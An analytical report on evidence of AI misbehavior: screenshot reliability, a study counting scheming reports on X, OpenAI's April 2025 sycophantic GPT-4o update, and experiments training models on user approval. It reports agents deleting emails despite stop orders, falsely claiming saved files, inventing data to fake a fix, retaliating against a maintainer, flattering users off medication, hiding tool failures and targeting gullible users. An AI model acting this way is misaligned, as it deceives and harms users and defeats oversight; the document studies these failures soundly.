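| Frequency | 1 in 10 million conversations | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cases per week | 1,200 | 120,000 | 12 million |
| Share that users post | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Screenshots per week | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The shocking failure leads to about 600 posted screenshots a year, enough to convince many people that the assistant is out of control. The dull failure leads to the same number, though it happens 100 times as often. Nobody posts about the unrecognized harm, which is 10,000 times as common as the shocking failure.

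### Edited, staged and misread screenshots

Some screenshots don't show a real failure. Anyone with an image editor can change the words in one, and a user can stage a genuine conversation by telling the assistant to play a villain and then cropping out the instruction. A link that opens the conversation on the provider's site is better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider such links impossible to doctor, and the links usually show much more of the exchange. But they cover chatbot conversations, so people showing what a coding agent did mostly have to rely on screenshots.

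Sometimes the user's instructions explain only part of what the assistant did. In one case from X, Gemini's visible reasoning showed that it treated the conversation as a test and planned to look objective while presenting another AI's work as raw material that Gemini had improved. The user seems to have asked for a mocking tone. The researchers thought this request was separate from Gemini's mistaken belief that it was being tested, but a reader who saw only the reasoning would not know about the request.

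People can also misread a genuine transcript. When a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. The tool had apparently misinterpreted the instruction and run the command on the whole drive instead of one folder. If so, the deletion was a serious error of skill rather than misbehavior.

Screenshots of assistants confessing to misbehavior are popular, but these confessions are as unreliable as those in complaints to the FTC. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug, then invented data to make the fix appear to work. It later said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". This stated motive adds little to the evidence of deception that the invented data already provide.

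Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a language model to reject posts that looked like jokes, scams or advertising, and to give lower scores to cases with a plausible innocent explanation. This should remove clumsy fakes, but a careful forgery can look just like a real screenshot. They could not verify one of their most alarming images, in which Claude appears to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarizes that reasoning for users.

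### Counting reports of scheming on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded their project. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend. Most evidence of scheming comes from laboratory tests, and critics object that some of these tests are artificial or push models into scheming. The researchers wanted to know whether similar behavior occurs in ordinary use.

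Existing incident databases were not much help because they depend heavily on news coverage. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database added just over sixty entries in June and July 2025, ranging from fraud to state-run campaigns. The database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues later found on X.

The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a shared chat, and contain either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock, surprise, fear or a similar reaction. The search was therefore itself biased toward the kinds of posts that spread, and it would generally have missed posts that described a deception in words alone.

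| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A cheap language model first screened the posts, with instructions to keep any that were doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their images and scored the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 means that scheming or related behavior is more likely than an innocent explanation, but the evidence is incomplete, the behavior is minor, or the source is questionable. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

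Not all 698 incidents are schemes, because the count also includes cases in which a system disobeyed openly or concealed something without pursuing a goal of its own. But many of the published examples are clearly misbehavior if the posts are accurate. An agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly ordered it to stop. Claude twice confirmed that it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, spent months telling someone who had suggested edits to the company's online encyclopedia about nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers.

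In all three cases, the user eventually had something to check the system's claims or actions against. The researchers found no clear example of a model whose written reasoning misrepresented how it had reached its answer. They suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to notice.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70 on a version of kappa for ordered scores). But they had picked posts that included examples of every behavior of interest. As with the graded Claude conversations, a check this small also can't rule out rare errors. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 to one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about half of the 895 reports would be false.

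METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists only 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. The gap between 44 and 698 shows how much the total depends on the method, but not how many of the 698 incidents are wrong, because METR used different sources as well as different standards.

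### Why the count rose

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI by 1.3. Growth in general talk about AI therefore can't explain the whole increase. Neither can scoring errors at a constant rate, which would have grown only as fast as the posts being scored.

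Growth in the use of agents might explain the rise. During those five months, several companies released more capable coding agents, as did the developers of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can act on a user's email and other accounts. Neither comparison measures how many people were using such tools. If agent use tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post clear evidence of misbehavior, the count would rise nearly fivefold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task.

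Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' own tendencies as possible causes of the increase in reports. They say that measuring those tendencies would require knowing the total number of interactions in which a model could have schemed. The increase is real and highly statistically significant, but the test doesn't show what caused it. Some press coverage was less careful. Common Dreams (2026) reported that the research showed chatbots "increasingly going rogue".

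The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that same month. News of the attack may have made people more alert to their own agents' behavior or more eager to post about it, so the increase is hard to interpret.

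The observatory had recorded more than 1,600 cases for 2026 when Eastern Eye (2026) reported on it, and software developers had posted most of them. In one case, a gym member in Australia had an OpenClaw agent that removed another person from the waiting list for a morning class to get its user a place. Developers may have the most trouble with agents, or they may use them more, check their work more closely and spend more time on X.

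### What one real transcript can prove

A single authentic transcript is enough to prove that a model can behave a certain way outside a laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "real-world proofs of existence". For example, a developer who claimed that its agent always obeys a stop command would have to withdraw the claim after one genuine counterexample, even if nobody knew how often the agent disobeyed.

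The highest-scoring incident is unusually well documented. An AI agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which were not explicitly designed to trigger such behavior. If the owner published them in full, a staged attack is less likely. The case is evidence that an agent can retaliate against someone who rejects its work.

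Public anger can also get a problem fixed quickly. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and promoted antisemitic conspiracy theories on X. xAI disabled the chatbot there within a day of the software update it later blamed. Anthropic took weeks to trace the server fault behind complaints about Claude that August, but no investigation was needed to see that something was wrong with Grok. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give another example, in which an incident reported on X forced Replit to change its coding agent.

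Musk first explained Grok's behavior by saying it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the Grok team then attributed the posts to an update on the night of July 7 that had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) pointed to a change in Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, which told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too. These explanations could all be partly right, but outsiders can't inspect xAI's systems to find out how much each one mattered.

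The frequency of Grok's antisemitic replies is better documented than in most viral cases, because Grok answers people publicly on X. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) states that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, so this was clearly not an isolated reply. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of replies Grok posted in that hour. The case reveals little about harm to users, since most of the people Grok attacked were not talking to it.

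### The protest over GPT-4o

Users can also get angry when a company removes a model they like. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and OpenAI had withdrawn one update that April for making it too agreeable, but many users wanted the model back. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), though The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it restored the model for paying subscribers.

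The protesters had practical reasons as well as emotional ones. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts about the August withdrawal. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it, and 6.3% did both. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

Some of the anger was about GPT-5's own faults. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who said that GPT-4o had given sharp critiques of their fiction, but that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly had not. If that is accurate, the protest in favor of an agreeable model included a complaint that its replacement was deceptive.

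The campaign continued for months under the hashtag #keep4o. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
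| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

These categories can't separate good support from flattery. Someone who felt that GPT-4o understood them might have had a patient listener, an assistant that agreed with everything, or some of both. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Users who relied on GPT-4o in that way would have had a strong motive to defend it.

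The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, or almost ten posts per account. They had 58 million views in total but averaged only about 945 each. Wu searched for a hashtag that mainly supporters used, so the collection can't show how many people were glad to see GPT-4o go or didn't care.

Another dispute began in September 2025, when OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. Of the posts with enough content to analyze, Wu classified 7.9% as mainly about this kind of intervention, including complaints that GPT-4o had become more rigid or less capable.

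On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said it had restored the model the previous August because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". By January, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because users without a subscription could no longer choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people, far more than the number of accounts posting the hashtag.

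The announcement set off what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in Fortune as another revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality. Posting peaked around the retirement, above its August level, but this time OpenAI went ahead and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The amount of public anger therefore doesn't predict what a company will do. OpenAI had given its customers no time to adjust in August, but by February it had given notice and most of them had moved to newer models.

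OpenAI says that feedback from the August protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including changes to their personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. An assistant can be warm without being flattering, but developers can't learn how to separate the two from posts by people who enjoyed both.

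## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Four months before users protested against the removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered people too much. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. That November, The New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users' approval influenced how OpenAI trained the update, which version it picked and whether to release it. Users' complaints then helped get the update withdrawn within days.

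### From release to rollback

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company said it changed when GPT-4o saved memories about users, improved the model's science and mathematics, and moved conversations toward "productive results". Employees called this version HH and its predecessor GG.

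| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG |
| April 24 and 25 | OpenAI releases HH to all users |
| April 25 | Chief executive Sam Altman agrees with a user on X who calls the model "very yes-man like" |
| April 27 | Altman calls recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI changes the system prompt late that night |
| April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |

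A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI could change the prompt within hours, so editing it was a useful stopgap while engineers replaced the model.

OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It gave no sample conversations, so the public examples come from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes Reddit users comparing replies that cheered on people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

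The best-known medication example is harder to assess. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* quotes the prompt, which an account critical of AI posted. The speaker has stopped taking medication and left their family, who they believe sent radio signals through the walls. In a screenshot, GPT-4o answered that it was proud of the person for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". An editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured answer. The screenshot may still be genuine, because a model can answer the same prompt differently and OpenAI was changing the model's instructions that week. But the exchange looks like a test of the model rather than a real patient's conversation.

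These examples show ChatGPT praising bad ideas and approving of dangerous choices that people said they had already made. The main evidence that it also fueled users' anger is OpenAI's own admission, which is fairly strong evidence because the company had little to gain from exaggerating the fault.

### How the training went wrong

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The model first learns from examples of good answers. OpenAI then trains it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

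The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among others. The feedback change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers, "likely amplifying" the shift.

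Two changes can pass a test separately but fail together. In a made-up example, training adds up an answer's scores from each signal and favors the answer with the higher total. One new signal comes from thumbs ratings, and another rewards a friendly tone.

| Signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30 | 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25 |
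| Primary and tone | 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
| All three | 1.80 | 1.85 |

If an engineer tested either new signal separately, the frank answer would score higher. With both signals in use, the flattering answer scores higher, so reinforcement learning makes flattery more common, even though the primary signal still gives the frank answer the same advantage as before. The real update may have worked differently. OpenAI disclosed only one new reward signal, gave no weights, and did not explain how the primary signal had restrained sycophancy.

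### What the checks found before launch

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide and health | High scores, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
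| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it feels, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check" | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Favorable |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the launch process did not include one | None |

OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it, and employees had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had research on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the launch process.

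The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. A team member said that HH "felt off", and according to the article, the team objected that it was too validating and too eager to keep the conversation going. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before users did.

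### Why the favorable user data decided the matter

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite its good test results. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user data had an institutional advantage over the testers' unease. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told them that participants in A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The testers had no comparable measure of their unease, and OpenAI reviewed general behavior less formally than the safety risks it already tracked.

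The good results were also less independent of one another than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings as one measure in the A/B test, so flattery could show up as an improvement. OpenAI had also tried several candidate versions on users, and picking the one called HH because users liked it best could have favored flattery again.

Side-by-side choices and return visits could have provided a separate check, but people may also choose flattering answers and return for them. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first but find them irritating after a week. OpenAI did not publish the length of the A/B test or the size of the differences, so outsiders can't tell whether a longer test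 would have detected such a change.

The decision to launch looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Testers can have misgivings about a good update, and OpenAI has not published how often this happened. If they objected to most new versions, their warning about HH would have carried little information. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI launched the update without testing a specific concern that it could have tested.

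### Which signals revealed the fault

OpenAI says that it spent the two days after the release monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations. It did not say which kind of feedback persuaded it. The public evidence consists mainly of posts on X and Reddit. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that dozens of users shared overly affirming replies on the ChatGPT subreddit. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered a complaint on X the day the rollout finished.

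OpenAI has not reported whether the share of thumbs-down ratings rose or fewer people returned after the update. Most users may have been content. In a blog post during the backlash, Goedecke pointed out that developers on X don't represent most of OpenAI's users, and that only the company knew how those users were responding to the new personality. He found it plausible that the average user enjoyed the validation. If so, the minority who complained publicly were right about the fault, and the average rating would have hidden it.

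Goedecke also argued that people objected because the model was bad at flattery, not because they disliked being flattered. The examples partly support him. Users tested ChatGPT with ideas they knew were terrible, so they could recognize undeserved praise at once. Regular users could also compare the new version with how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, as Claude's users did when its answers got worse.

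Earlier warnings had not led to a fix. In March, Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Because the emails praised ChatGPT, a system that counted complaints would probably have missed them. On April 18, a week before the rollout, an X user called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. He was presumably using GG, the earlier version, although he could have been in an A/B test of a newer one.

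GG was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. Altman's post of April 27 referred to "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions. They report that OpenAI restored GG rather than an older version to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI later said it had also adjusted the system prompt of the model it kept in use. The complaints had exposed how much worse HH was than GG, but they did not eliminate the sycophancy the two versions shared.

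The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't measure the harm done by HH, which was the default for only a few days, and the count alone can't show what part any version of ChatGPT played in each crisis. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and material that exploits children, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

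### Whether thumbs data alone caused the failure

People often summarize the episode by saying that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings and it learned to flatter users. The Times investigation gives a similar explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined HH after the rollback and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first account, which emphasized short-term feedback, is also consistent with this summary.

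In its longer account, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on the combined effect of several changes, including the new reward signal based on thumbs ratings. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Willison (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison compared the prompts from before and after the Sunday-night change, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on. In its May 2 account, OpenAI presented the new prompt as a remedy but did not list the old one as a cause. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than training, which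 suggests the old prompt was not the main cause.

If OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in HH, the ratings can't explain why GG was already sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. But OpenAI's first account describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. The company may have used the ratings in some other form before April, but it has not reconciled the two statements.

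OpenAI could settle the question by training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring sycophancy in both versions. It has not published such a comparison. Experiments elsewhere show that training on user approval can produce similar behavior, but they can't show how much of HH's behavior came from such training. The disclosures support the narrower claim that thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse and that no other part of the process stopped it.

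### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even small updates. In its first account, it said it would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could reduce compliments that users tire of, but not flattery that they continue to enjoy or never recognize.

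Outsiders could not check most of this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months later, noted that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

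### Measurements since then

OpenAI published its first results for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that could draw a sycophantic reply, where lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Latest version of GPT-4o | 0.145 |
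| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in April. In a random sample of answers, GPT-5's fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary and gave only the relative change, so the 69% drop could mean a fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The comparison was also with that summer's GPT-4o rather than HH. OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score for HH, so nobody outside the company can say how much its sycophancy differed from that of the versions before and after it.

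Using a sycophancy score in training can also lead to reward hacking, because the model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes this objection in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He accepts that replacing blatant flattery with a subtler kind is a large short-term improvement, but fears that models will learn to flatter without users noticing. Complaints and measured sycophancy could then both fall while some of the harm continued. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out, because its discussion of them doesn't compare the grader's scores with human judgments.

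The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no section on sycophancy, but the card does cover a related problem, emotional reliance. OpenAI tested for this in long simulated conversations in which an artificial user tries to draw out bad replies. The main GPT-5.6 model, Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy in 95.3% of its messages, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 98.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI designed the conversations to be difficult, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. They also can't be treated as a continuation of the 2025 sycophancy scores, because an assistant can praise a hopeless business plan without making the user emotionally dependent on the assistant.

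The same card describes a safer use of user feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and checked whether new models made the same mistake. Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5. The test covers only errors that someone noticed, but a model can't improve its result just by being agreeable, because the users' reports supply the test cases and a grader checks the facts.

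OpenAI has also begun to test new models before release by having them reply in past conversations, a method it describes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An automated grader then checks the new replies for misbehavior. In a study of GPT-5.4, among problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. It would have suited the situation in April 2025 better than an A/B test because it examines the model's behavior rather than whether people liked it. It works best for problems the grader has instructions to find, although OpenAI also searched Sol's replies for new kinds. For ChatGPT conversations, it regenerates only the last reply in an exchange the user had with an older model, so it can't show how a person's beliefs might change over weeks of talking to the new one.

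## What happens when models are trained on user approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's flattery came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other researchers have trained models on user approval in ways that make its effects easier to isolate. Most simulated the users, but Meta and the company behind the code editor Cursor used feedback from their own customers.

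### How ratings become training

In the usual method, a developer collects users' reactions, trains a reward model to predict them, and trains the assistant to give answers the reward model scores highly. The developer then releases the updated assistant and repeats the process with reactions to its new answers.

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple example. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, then:

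expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The result is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated, but the outcome was similar. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

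This is a favorable case for training on approval, because the programmer can read the suggested code before accepting it. Even here, a suggestion gets the full 0.75 if the programmer overlooks a bug in it.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when users are easier to mislead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, because repeatedly releasing a changing model to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both groups, and repeated the process with the updated assistant.

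| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as stealing or drinking | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A ticket or reservation, although the booking tool always failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
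| Politics | An opinion on a divisive issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant called this "more like a temporary loan" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

Williams and colleagues had designed the conversations so that bad behavior would get high ratings. In the advice setting, simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and rated later replies highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how often approval training would corrupt a real product, but it does show that this training can override a model's safety training without anyone instructing the model to deceive. The original assistant behaved well in nearly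 all these conversations, but its replies varied by chance, and the occasional bad ones were enough for the training to reinforce. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, changed in the same direction.

### When only a few users can be exploited

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward an assistant for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Only the "gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The assistant could also read notes about each user, similar to a memory feature, and these described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

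Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while treating everyone else normally. It could also learn from cues less obvious than a description such as "gullible". In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes about them differed only in favorite color, and the assistant learned to encourage harm with users who liked red. In another version, the users' opening messages were identical, so the assistant had to rely on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

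Average ratings can easily miss this kind of targeting. In the following made-up example, approval among the exploitable 2% rises from 50% to 90%.

| | Share of ratings | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable users | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| All users | 100% | 79.4% | 80.2% |

The overall rate rises by only 0.8 points. An A/B test with 10,000 ratings for each version has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so it couldn't distinguish the change from chance. A larger test could detect the rise, but the rise would look like an improvement. To find the harm, the developer would have to read conversations with the affected users, but it may not know what those users have in common.

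Publicly available safety tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues used two tests for sycophancy, which involve quiz questions and feedback on work such as poems, and one for toxic language. When only 2% of users in training were gameable, the assistant scored about the same as before training. That makes sense, because a quiz question doesn't contain the cues the assistant had learned to associate with gameable users.

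### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. But they improved the assistant's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard worked.

The second safeguard was a filter that used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations so that the assistant wouldn't learn from them as good examples. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was consistently best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the assistant still learned bad behavior from borderline cases that got through.

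In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim false successes, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Complaints are also less likely to reveal this behavior than false bookings, which travelers discover at the airport, because someone who was talked out of a trip may never learn that the tool had failed.

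Reading the assistant's reasoning would not have been a reliable check. When the researchers had a trained assistant reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being and rarely stated harmful intent openly.

### Hearts on Meta's assistant

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand.

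The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, measured as activity 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Hearts are rare, so a 10-point difference is very large. People who left hearts may also have liked the chatbot more from the start, so persuading others to leave hearts might not bring them back.

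Researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model ranked the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at separating factual answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve mainly tone. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward refusals.

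The predictions were accurate for whole models. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and the average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions in live A/B tests. A developer can use such a score to predict before release whether users will like a new version, but if users enjoy flattery, a flattering version will also score well.

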